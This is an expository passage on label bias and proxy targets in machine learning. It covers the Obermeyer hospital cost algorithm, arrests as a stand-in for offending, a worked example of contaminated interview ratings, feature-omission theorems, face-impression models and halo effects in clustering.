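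Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the health, rather than the costs, of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses is itself a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, so if Black patients had less access to care, the count probably understated the gap.

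The two results fit together because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Even with the particular illnesses held constant, the difference was $1,144. They had fewer costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but more for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds insurance coverage and referral patterns. In the firm's notation, the diagram would be:

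illness → care received → cost

access, trust, referrals → care received

An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of people who get less care than they should. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because past costs and patterns of treatment carry the same information.

Whether cost was the wrong target depends on the programme's aim, which the hospital did not write down. If the aim was to find expensive patients, the label was fine. Saving money was part of the aim, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations and do not reduce costs overall. A measure of illness, or the cost of avoidable emergencies, would have been closer to the purpose of preventing deteriorations.

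### What changed when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, each with a different label. They tested the models on the held-out third of the data. The table shows what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
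|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients the new model selected accounted for a smaller share of total costs, as expected, but for almost as much of the avoidable cost and considerably more of the illness. A hospital whose goal was to improve health would have given up very little by switching.

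People often quote a more dramatic figure from the paper, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent in the Black share of patients automatically identified. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no model has in advance, so 46.5 per cent is a better measure of the gap than of what a new label can achieve.

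Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Within each band of the algorithm's score, if the hospital had picked patients at random, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, and if it had picked those with the worst predicted health, 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. At the time of publication, they hoped to include such improvements in a future version.

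### Later work on the same case

Mhasawade and colleagues tested whether giving a model each patient's race would fix a racial gap in predicted costs. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released, covering 48,784 patient-years, and first trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients cost more than Black patients but had fewer chronic conditions. Adding race closed the cost gap but widened the gap in illness.

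This happened because the model had become better at predicting a biased label. It had learned that Black patients cost less than White patients with similar records, so it lowered their scores. A developer who checked only how well the model predicted costs would have seen an improvement.

Mhasawade and colleagues explain when a second label can reveal such a problem. If the second label is unbiased in their sense and the target causes it, then patients with the same score who differ by race on that label must also differ by race on the target. Finding no difference is less informative, because noise in the label can hide a real one. The method needs at least one unbiased label. Mhasawade and colleagues treat chronic conditions as unbiased, which is doubtful if some patients go undiagnosed.

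Other researchers have used the case to test tools for choosing labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applied a method called AEquity to total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. AEquity's developers report that 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, were enough to identify the least biased label. If that holds elsewhere, a team could compare labels before collecting a full data set. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* instead examines how the choice of features affects the result.

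*Representational Veracity* claims that an ordinary evaluation of construct validity would have approved cost as a measure of how sick patients are. A convergent check probably would have approved it, since sicker patients do cost more. But cost would have failed a discriminant check of whether equally sick groups have equal costs, so the psychologists' methods could have caught the problem.

### A target that no record contains

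Better labels can fix the mistake of using cost as a label for illness, but not the mistake described in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023). The paper's main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana was helping to develop models to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But another algorithm, trained on the same data, learned that having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

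Doctors explained that because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, they often sent pneumonia patients who had asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might have sent these patients home.

Doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. The records counted deaths accurately, but under the care that patients actually received, which depended on how ill they seemed. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. More records would only have given a more precise estimate of asthmatics' survival under that care, and Tal suggests that the bias tends to become more pronounced as data improve.

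He proposes three questions for anyone choosing a label, answered here for the pneumonia model.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do the labels actually reflect? | Recorded deaths |
| What should the labels reflect? | Actual deaths |
| How does that differ from what the decision-maker wants to know? | The doctor wants to know about deaths under equal care |

Tal says developers now pay attention to the first two questions but seldom ask the third. He compares them to physicists who build atomic clocks. Physicists define the second, the unit of time, by reference to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. They therefore vary the density of atoms in the clock, estimate what the frequency would be at zero density, and report how uncertain the estimate is. They don't call a clock accurate just because it agrees with another clock.

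Tal rejects the objection that machine learning is only meant to find patterns in the world as it is. He says this objection confuses the labels with the target they stand for. He is right about models that people use to make decisions, but an insurer that only wanted to forecast deaths could use the pneumonia model unchanged.

His claim about better data needs a qualification. Records of ordinary practice cannot supply the missing outcomes, but an experiment sometimes can. In the pneumonia case, the experiment would have meant giving all patients the same care and so withholding treatment from asthmatics, which no hospital should do. The firm could run its experiment more easily, because its target sentence specifies the usual training and it could give one year's recruits only that, with no extra help for weak starters.

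The hospital algorithm has this difficulty too. The hospital ultimately wants to know who would benefit most from the programme, which requires comparing each patient's health with and without it. Health systems assume, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but even a perfect measure of illness would not test that assumption.

### Arrest as a label for offending

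Courts in the United States use models to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend if released. Nobody records every offence, so the models learn from arrests. An arrest also depends on where the police patrol, whom they stop and whether anyone reports the crime. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing algorithms as another example of the problem they describe, because measured crime partly reflects greater scrutiny of some groups.

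Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, 100 of whom commit an offence in a given year. The police arrest 40 of the offenders in the heavily patrolled district and 20 in the other. A model trained on these arrests, with address as an input, will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and new arrests will match that rating every year.

Researchers studying health cost could turn to diagnoses and blood tests, but offending has no good equivalent. A conviction normally follows an arrest, so convictions reflect the same selection as arrests. Surveys that ask people about their own offences don't rely on police records but do depend on honest answers, and surveys of victims count crimes without reliably identifying who committed them. The records also provide little information about what detained defendants would have done if released.

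Standard fairness tests do not protect against a biased label. In the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, journalists at ProPublica argued that its errors differed by race, and the company replied that its scores meant the same for each group. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that neither definition of fairness stops a model from preserving a bias already in the recorded outcome.

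A developer can still do a sensitivity analysis. In the two districts, the conclusion that the first has more offenders holds only if they are less than twice as likely to be caught as those in the second. People who know the local police can at least argue about whether that is plausible. The developer can also give up the larger claim about offending and call the output "risk of re-arrest". The court would then have to decide whether a person's chance of being arrested is a good enough reason to detain them.

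### When a cheap proxy is the better choice

When a direct measure is too scarce or too noisy to train on, a plentiful proxy sometimes gives better predictions, even if it is somewhat biased. Developers often defend proxies this way, but it was a poor defence of the cost label because the hospital already had the diagnoses in the same records.

*Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined ten recent papers on clinical decision-support tools that read free text in health records. In three of the papers, the researchers knew that their label did not match the clinical goal. One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by official criteria, but trained on past decisions that had not always followed those criteria, because relabelling would have taken too long. Another wanted to catch undiagnosed depression in cancer patients, but its only labels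 were recorded diagnoses. The third wanted to recommend the best treatment for back pain, but had records only of the treatment patients were referred to. Ten papers are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

Kernahan and colleagues note that developers often defend such tools as better than nothing, but object that automating past decisions can entrench old standards and distract from the original problem. Their objection seems right for the depression tool, which learns to miss the patients it was meant to find. The referral tool might still be useful for saving time, as long as nobody claims it follows the criteria.

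The firm can work out roughly when its own proxy would win. Suppose it has 20 features that could predict half of the variance in competence and half of the variance in confidence, and that these predictable parts also correlate 0.3. With perfect weights, a model's predictions would correlate 0.71 with competence. Training on several thousand interview scores would give about 0.60, and more interviews would hardly raise it. Now suppose a trial week measures competence without bias but with a random error whose variance is as large as that of competence itself. A linear model trained on *n* trial weeks would reach approximately

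0.71 × √(0.5 / (0.5 + 30/(n − 22)))

where 30 is the number of features times the variance they leave unexplained in the trial scores (20 × 1.5).

| Training label | Approximate correlation with competence |
|---|---|
| Several thousand interview scores | 0.60 |
| 100 trial weeks | 0.53 |
| 170 trial weeks | 0.60 |
| 500 trial weeks | 0.67 |

With fewer than about 170 trial weeks, the firm would predict competence better from the contaminated scores. That threshold depends heavily on how contaminated the scores are. If interviewers gave competence a weight of 0.3 and confidence 0.8, about 50 trial weeks would be enough to predict competence better than the scores would. Using fewer features would also lower the threshold, since the model would have less to estimate.

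Correlation doesn't show whom a model's errors disadvantage. If the traits are normally distributed and the firm hires the top tenth by the interview-trained model, its recruits' confidence will average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, against 0.37 with perfect weights. The interview-trained model's errors consistently count against reserved people, whereas errors from a small set of trial weeks could favor or disadvantage them. A firm that only wants better shift supervisors may accept this, but a hospital deciding who gets extra nursing has less excuse, particularly when the people who lose out already receive less care.

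A firm with 100 trial weeks should therefore probably train on its interview scores, but it still needs the trials to check how far the model favours confident applicants, and perhaps to correct the predictions statistically.

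## What a supervised model learns from a contaminated rating

Suppose the firm trains a model on its interview scores, because it has thousands of them and only 100 trial weeks. How well the model predicts competence depends on the features as well as the ratings, and the wrong features can make its predictions a much poorer guide to competence than the ratings themselves.

### The model predicts the average rating

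Models of numerical ratings usually minimise squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predictions and ratings. Suppose four applicants have the same features, and their interviewers rated them 5, 6, 6 and 9. The model can't tell the applicants apart, so it has to predict the same number for all of them. The mean rating, 6.5, gives the smallest squared error.

The same is true for any set of features. If the model predicts c for everyone who has them, its expected squared error is

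E[(rating − c)² | features] = Var(rating | features) + (E[rating | features] − c)²

where E[rating | features] is the average rating among all applicants with those features. The choice of c has no effect on the variance, and the squared bracket is zero when c equals the average. With enough interviews, and a model flexible enough to fit the pattern, the predictions therefore approach E[rating | features]. Substituting the rating equation, rating = 0.6T + 0.5U + e, gives

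E[rating | features] = 0.6 E[T | features] + 0.5 E[U | features]

The random error e drops out because it averages zero whatever the features are. In a small sample the model partly fits this error, such as a low rating from an interviewer with a headache, but more interviews average it out. The confidence term remains because it is a real pattern in the ratings, and more data only helps the model estimate it more precisely.

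Other common ways of training also teach the model to predict interviewers' judgements. If the label is a yes or no, such as "recommended for hire", the usual loss function (cross-entropy) leads the model towards the probability that an interviewer would recommend someone with those features. Minimising absolute error leads it towards the median rating for those features.

### When confidence is easier to see than competence

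The model's score combines estimates of the two traits, so how much it reflects competence depends on the features as well as on the weights 0.6 and 0.5. If the features carry little information about competence, the model's estimate of it will hardly differ from one applicant to the next, and competence can account for less than half of the variation in scores despite its larger weight.

Suppose the firm has two features. One comes from software that measures confidence (U) exactly from a recording of the applicant. The other is the score on a short written test of competence (X) with a reliability of 0.3, meaning that 30 per cent of the variance in test scores reflects competence and the rest is noise. The test score therefore correlates √0.3, or 0.55, with competence. If X has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of competence from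 the two features is

E[T | X, U] = 0.51X + 0.22U

Confidence gets some weight here because confident applicants are slightly more competent and the test leaves a lot of doubt. A model trained on the ratings approaches

0.6(0.51X + 0.22U) + 0.5U = 0.31X + 0.63U

Of the 0.63 points for each unit of confidence, 0.13 is a reasonable inference about competence and 0.50 is the interviewers' bonus.

Of two more applicants, Grace is one standard deviation above average on the test and one below in confidence, and Hugo is the reverse. The model gives Grace −0.32 and Hugo +0.32, so the firm prefers Hugo. The best estimate of competence from the same information is +0.30 for Grace and −0.30 for Hugo.

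The table compares this model with two others, assuming ample data for each.

| Features | Trained on | Correlation with rating | Correlation with confidence | Correlation with competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and confidence | Ratings | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Test and confidence | Competence itself | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Test only | Ratings | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The firm would see only the 0.74, which looks respectable, although the model mostly measures confidence. If the firm replaced its interviews with this model, it would also judge competence much less accurately. A single interviewer's rating correlates 0.75 with competence, compared with 0.48 for the model, because an interviewer learns things about competence that the two features leave out.

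The firm cannot train the model in the middle row because it never recorded competence, but that model shows the best result anyone could get from these features. More interviews will not move the firm from 0.48 towards 0.59, because with only two features, a hundred interviews would already bring the firm's model within about 0.01 of its own limit.

### Taking confidence out of the features

If the firm drops the confidence measure and trains on the test alone, the predictions' correlation with the ratings falls from 0.74 to 0.41, but their correlation with competence rises from 0.48 to 0.55. Anyone choosing features by held-out accuracy would see only the drop and reject the change. The ratings are as contaminated as before, but the model can now rank people only by their test scores.

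Whether dropping confidence helps depends on how good the test is.

| Reliability of the test | Correlation with competence, confidence included | Correlation with competence, test only | Best possible with both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the test is very poor, the firm does better to keep confidence as an input, because its modest correlation with competence outweighs the harm it does. Keeping and dropping confidence work equally well when the test's reliability is about 0.16. With a perfect test, confidence adds nothing to the judgment of competence, but a model trained on the ratings still gives it weight, and the correlation between the model's predictions and competence falls from 1.00 to 0.84.

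But deleting the column may not remove the information. Suppose other features, such as the length of an applicant's answers, still explain half of the variance in confidence. The model's correlation with confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.62, but its correlation with competence stays at 0.48. If the remaining features explain a tenth of the variance, the correlation with competence rises only to 0.52. The firm would have to remove nearly all the information about confidence to get most of the benefit.

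### How much a rich set of features gives away

That is hard to do with text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created a biased label by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's. They then converted the CVs, essays, transcripts and letters into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text, and trained models on the biased label without gender as an input.

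A model predicted gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. The AUC was still 0.81 after the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious cues with neutral wording.

To measure how much bias the admissions model had absorbed, they used a language model to rewrite each application with male cues and with female cues, and compared the predicted scores. They also proved what the difference should be for a label of this kind:

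bias of the model = bias when trained on the true scores + 2b × s

Here 2b is the artificial gap between men and women, and s is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that an applicant is male. If the features revealed nothing about gender, s would be zero and the model would inherit none of the gap. With these embeddings s was 0.912, so the model inherited 91 per cent of it. When b reached 2.5, the top fifth of applicants included almost no women, and its true scores had fallen too.

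Even when trained on the original scores, without the artificial gap, the model rated the female version of an application 0.67 points higher than the male version. The embeddings probably missed some quality that was more common among female applicants, and the model used gender as a proxy for it. Isley and colleagues do not think the admissions officers favoured women, because models with more detailed information about academic records showed almost no such bias. They suggest that a missing feature might also explain why a hiring algorithm at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which people usually blame on the company's past hiring decisions. It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether its labels are biased or a feature is missing, but the remedies differ, because better labels would not supply a missing feature.

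The experiment is unusually clean because the researchers created the bias themselves and made it depend only on gender. Real interviewers may favour confident people more for some jobs than for others, in which case the formula would not hold exactly.

### A theorem about leaving features out

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives a general result about when a model does better with fewer features. Let Y be the target and Y′ the proxy label. Two models both learn to predict Y′ from ample data. The simple one uses features X, and its predictions are Ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X]. The complex one also uses Z, and its predictions are Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]. The theorem compares their squared errors on the target:

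E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = G − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

where G = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]

If the result is positive, adding Z has made the model worse at predicting the target. G is the amount by which Z improves prediction of the *proxy*, but it counts against the complex model here. This is because adding Z makes the predictions vary among people who share the same X, and that variation is error unless it follows the target. The covariance measures how much the two vary together. If it is zero or negative on average, leaving Z out is at least as good, and strictly better whenever Z changes the predictions.

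The paper derives a simpler sign condition for the case where Z is a single feature and the complex model is linear in it. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is unrelated to the target or is associated with the proxy and the target in opposite directions. The developer can estimate Z's relationship with the proxy from the training data, but needs either an assumption or a reference measure to determine its relationship with the target.

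The firm's example does not meet this condition, because among applicants with the same test score, confidence covaries positively with both the rating (0.61) and competence (0.21). Leaving confidence out still reduces the squared error on competence from 0.84 to 0.72. In the theorem's formula, G is 0.386 and twice the covariance is 0.264, a difference of 0.12 in favour of the simple model. The sign condition is sufficient but therefore not necessary, and a developer who kept every feature that failed it would keep some harmful ones.

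For a linear model with normally distributed variables, the formula gives an exact rule. Let c be the slope of the proxy on Z among people with the same X, and t the slope of the target. The difference in squared error is then

c(c − 2t) × Var(Z | X)

so adding Z helps only if t has the same sign as c and is more than half as large. For confidence, c is 0.63 and t is 0.22, which is too small. If a label had no systematic error, t would equal c and every feature with any predictive value would help.

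These results are for squared error, which also penalises predictions for being too spread out. A firm that only wants to rank applicants doesn't care about the spread, so a model with lower squared error can still be worse for its purpose. With a test reliability of 0.1, for example, leaving out confidence lowers the squared error but makes the ranking worse.

### Neighbourhood as a predictor of arrest

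The paper's main example uses arrests as a label for offending. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. It takes fewer offences to get three arrests there, so that person has probably offended less and, other things being equal, will offend less in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will therefore rate the less dangerous person as the higher risk.

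Past arrests are a *collider*, a variable with two causes, in this case policing and offending. Even if policing and offending are unrelated in the population, they are negatively related among people with the same arrest record.

The preprint of *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* works through an example with an artificial population, in which every variable has a variance of 1. Policing and offending each raise arrests with a weight of 0.4, and policing raises offending with a weight β. Causes other than neighbourhood give a person's past and future offending a covariance of 0.4. When β is zero, among people with the same arrest record, policing has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending. Because the signs are opposite, the model should not use the neighbourhood.

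As β grows, neighbourhood becomes more predictive of actual offending. By the preprint's equations, the signs are opposite only until β reaches about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out gives lower squared error until β reaches about 0.38. So for most of the range where dropping neighbourhood reduces the error, the sign condition would not have identified it as a feature to drop.

The researchers then turned to real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted re-arrest from age and number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. Since nobody knows who really went on to offend, they simulated it, giving each person a probability of

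logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1, Z is 1 for a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this gives a 43 per cent chance of offending outside such a district. Inside one, the chance is 21 per cent if ρ is −1.

The simple model predicted the simulated offences better, as measured by AUC, when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The arrest records fit both possibilities equally well. If police patrol some districts heavily for reasons unrelated to crime, a negative ρ is plausible. If they patrol where people offend most, ρ may be positive, and dropping the district would discard useful information. The simulation therefore doesn't settle which model a court should use, but it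 shows that the choice depends on the assumed value of ρ.

### Predicting health need with fewer features

The second case study returns to the hospital algorithm that used cost as a label for health need. Obermeyer's team improved that model by changing the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how much a developer could gain by changing the features while keeping the cost label.

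The researchers trained two models to predict the following year's costs, using the synthetic patient data that the team had released. The complex model had 150 predictors, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simple one had 128, all about current health. The researchers then imagined care programmes of various sizes, each enrolling the patients with the highest predicted costs, and counted how many enrolled patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year.

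At every size, the simple model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients, probably because past costs partly reflect access to care. If two patients are equally ill today, the one who cost more last year will probably cost more next year too, in some cases because that patient has better insurance or lives nearer a hospital. Past costs therefore help to predict future costs but do little to show which patient is sicker.

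The researchers removed all 22 predictors together, so the comparison does not show which ones caused the harm. Age, for example, might have been worth keeping. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the simple model's real advantage could be larger than measured.

Removing features is a second-best remedy, and the paper presents collecting better labels as the most direct one. It also suggests that a sample of true labels too small for training might still be large enough for choosing features, but the firm's 100 trial weeks would be too few even for that. Because the trial scores are noisy, the two models' correlations of 0.48 and 0.55 with competence would fall to about 0.34 and 0.39 with the trial scores, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.09. The firm would need well over a thousand trials to be reasonably sure which model was better, so it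 would have to rely mostly on judgement about what each feature measures.

### When more features do help

The preprint also proves that, given ample data, adding a feature can never make predictions of the target worse if the proxy equals the target plus error that is independent of the features. Small models are therefore not better in general, and the usual advice to include every available feature is right for labels with only random error, such as Rating A in the table of six applicants.

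A feature that mainly carries information about the target still helps when the label is contaminated. Suppose the firm adds a second written test, as unreliable as the first but with independent noise, and keeps the confidence measure. The model's correlation with competence rises from 0.48 to 0.57, and its correlation with confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.87. If the firm also drops the confidence measure, the correlation with competence reaches 0.68. The firm therefore gains more from spending money on better measures of competence than on more interviews, even if it never corrects a rating.

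Isley and colleagues found the same pattern in their admissions data. When they added embeddings to features based on the admissions officers' criteria, the model predicted the biased scores more accurately and the original scores less accurately.

### Faces that belong to nobody

So far, the evidence that models learn the raters' impressions has come from formulas and from labels that researchers deliberately distorted. Judgements of faces provide a more natural test. In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to generate about 1,000 realistic faces. They collected 1,020,000 ratings, with at least 30 people rating each face on each of 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness and intelligence.

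The people in the pictures don't exist, so no fact about how clever or trustworthy they are could have influenced the raters. A model that predicts these ratings can only be predicting impressions. A linear model using 512 features of each image explained between half and nearly four fifths of the variance in the average rating for most attributes. For almost every attribute, more faces and more raters improved the predictions. In an ordinary project, a developer would take that improvement as a sign that the model was getting better at recognising clever people.

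Impressions also depend on which faces people rate. In the beauty-filter study, ratings of intelligence and attractiveness correlated 0.57 across the original photographs, compared with 0.01 in Peterson and colleagues' set. Peterson and colleagues attribute part of the difference between their results and earlier ones to the children's faces in their set. So a firm that estimates how much its interviewers reward confidence among graduates can't assume the same figure for warehouse staff.

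Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, used the same faces and ratings to study 43 versions of CLIP, none of which had been trained on the ratings. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions collected from the web. For each face, they calculated how much better it matched "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" than "a photo of someone who is devious", and did the same for the other attributes. They then correlated these scores with the average human ratings. The table gives the mean correlations for models trained on about 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion captioned pictures.

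| Attribute | 80 million | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Age | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

The models matched people best on attributes that people agree about. Across the 34 attributes, agreement among the human raters correlated between 0.72 and 0.76 with how closely the models matched them. In a regression covering 27 of the models, rater agreement was the strongest predictor of the match. Training set size had a smaller effect, and model size had no detectable effect. This would be expected if the captions behave like a very large panel of interviewers, where individual writers' peculiar opinions cancel out and their shared impressions remain.

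Wolfe and colleagues conclude that impressions of traits nobody can see in a face appear only in models trained on the largest data set. This holds for trustworthiness but not for sexual orientation, where the match was already 0.30 at 80 million pictures and rose to 0.49 at 2 billion, or for "smart", where it reached 0.45 at 400 million and did not improve. Individual models also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in the correlations for trustworthiness at the largest scale. Some of the odder results may come from the wording of the captions. "Alert", for instance, had no opposite, so the researchers compared it with "a photo of someone". The regression also treated 918 combinations of model and attribute as independent, although they came from only 27 models and 34 attributes, which makes its results look more certain than they are. The formula for the firm's model does not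 strictly apply to CLIP, because CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions instead of minimising squared error on a rating.

A model's impression of a real person could in principle be right, since real faces belong to people with real traits. But Sutherland and Young (2022), reviewing research on the impressions people form from faces, report that their accuracy is limited at best. A model that matched human impressions perfectly would be no more accurate than the people it learned from.

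It may be unclear which impression a model has learned. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) point out in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* that judgements of faces are so strongly correlated that two to four underlying dimensions account for most of the variation. A model trained on ratings of who looks like a criminal might have learned who looks masculine instead, if raters link the two.

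CLIP is old for this field, but work on newer models that handle both images and text suggests something similar. *StylisticBias* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 generated faces and 50 versions of each, with one visual attribute changed in each version. A few cues accounted for most of the bias in the models' judgements of the people shown. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that such models systematically overrate attractiveness, and describes the wider evidence as mixed on whether they agree with people about faces. One possible explanation for the overrating is that the models have also learned people's rating habits, such as a reluctance to call anyone ugly. The firm's model would likewise learn the generosity of an interviewer at the Leeds office if it knew where each applicant had applied.

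## What clustering finds in contaminated ratings

A firm that distrusts its competence scores might drop the label and cluster applicants by their marks on the interview form, looking for types of applicant. The marks are just as contaminated when used as features, so this may be no more neutral than training a model on the scores. If one overall impression raises or lowers all of an applicant's marks, the clusters will mostly sort applicants by that impression.

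### Three ways of grouping cases

*K-means* divides cases into k clusters, where the user chooses k in advance. Each cluster has a centre, and the algorithm tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between the cases and their centres:

Σ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of ratings for case i, and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes k-means as alternating between assigning every case to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its cases. The result can depend on where the centres start, and k-means returns k clusters even when the data contain none.

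The sum falls fastest when the algorithm splits the cases along the direction in which they are most spread out. Principal component analysis finds that direction. The first principal component is the weighted combination of ratings that varies most from case to case, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each later component varies most among the combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Ding and He proved in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* that these components solve a relaxed version of the k-means problem, in which a case can belong to a cluster by degrees. *Solving clustering as ill-posed problem* (2022) explains that the solution for k clusters consists of the first k − 1 components, so a split into two should roughly follow the first component.

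*Mean shift* finds places where cases are dense. From each starting point, it averages the cases within a fixed radius, moves to that average and repeats until it stops moving. Each stopping point becomes the centre of a cluster. The user chooses the radius instead of the number of clusters, and with a large enough radius the algorithm can return a single cluster. A second centre has to lie some distance from the first, and cases that far apart usually differ along the direction of greatest spread.

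*Latent class analysis* treats group membership as an unobserved cause of people's answers. Its central assumption, as Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, is that answers within a class are unrelated to one another, so the classes must account for every correlation in the data. The analysis gives each person a probability of belonging to each class. When all the answers are on continuous scales, researchers call the method latent profile analysis. If all the ratings correlate positively, the simplest classes that could produce those correlations are one high on everything and one low on everything.

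### Ten ratings that share a halo

Suppose the firm's form has ten scales, five for technical skills such as scheduling and stock control, and five for dealing with people. The interviewer's overall impression of the applicant (H) affects all ten. Technical skill (A) affects only the first five, and skill with people (B) only the others:

technical rating = 0.6H + 0.4A + e

people rating = 0.6H + 0.4B + e

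H, A and B are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each rating has its own random error with variance 0.48, which brings the rating's total variance to 1. The applicants vary continuously and don't form separate groups.

Two ratings from the same set have a correlation of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two from different sets have a correlation of 0.6² = 0.36. These two numbers determine the principal components. Multiplying the correlation table by a component's weights gives the same weights back, scaled by the component's *eigenvalue*, which equals its variance.

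- With equal weights on all ten ratings, every row gives 1 + 4(0.52) + 5(0.36) = 4.88.
- With positive weights on the technical ratings and equal negative weights on the people ratings, the result is 1 + 4(0.52) − 5(0.36) = 1.28.
- Any weights that add up to zero within one set and ignore the other give 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. Each set of five allows four independent patterns of this kind, so this eigenvalue occurs eight times.

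The variances of the components add up to 10, the total variance of the ten ratings. The first component is the applicant's average rating and accounts for 49 per cent of the total. The contrast between technical and people ratings accounts for 13 per cent.

When k-means splits normally distributed data in half, the average squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre falls by 2/π (about 0.64) times the variance perpendicular to the cut. The table compares the cut k-means would choose with others the firm might prefer.

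| How the applicants are divided | Average squared distance to the cluster's centre |
|---|---|
| One group | 10.00 |
| Above or below the mean on average rating | 6.89 |
| Above or below the mean on overall impression (H) | 7.71 |
| Better technical ratings or better people ratings | 9.19 |
| Above or below the mean on technical skill (A) | 9.49 |

K-means therefore divides applicants by their average rating. Dividing them perfectly by technical skill would barely reduce the distance, so the algorithm would discard that division even if someone supplied it.

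The average rating is 0.6H + 0.2A + 0.2B plus a small error. Its variance is 0.488, so the rating correlates 0.6/√0.488 = 0.86 with the halo and 0.2/√0.488 = 0.29 with each trait. The firm would probably name the higher cluster "strong candidates". In that cluster, 83 per cent of applicants made a better than average impression, but only 59 per cent are better than average at the technical work.

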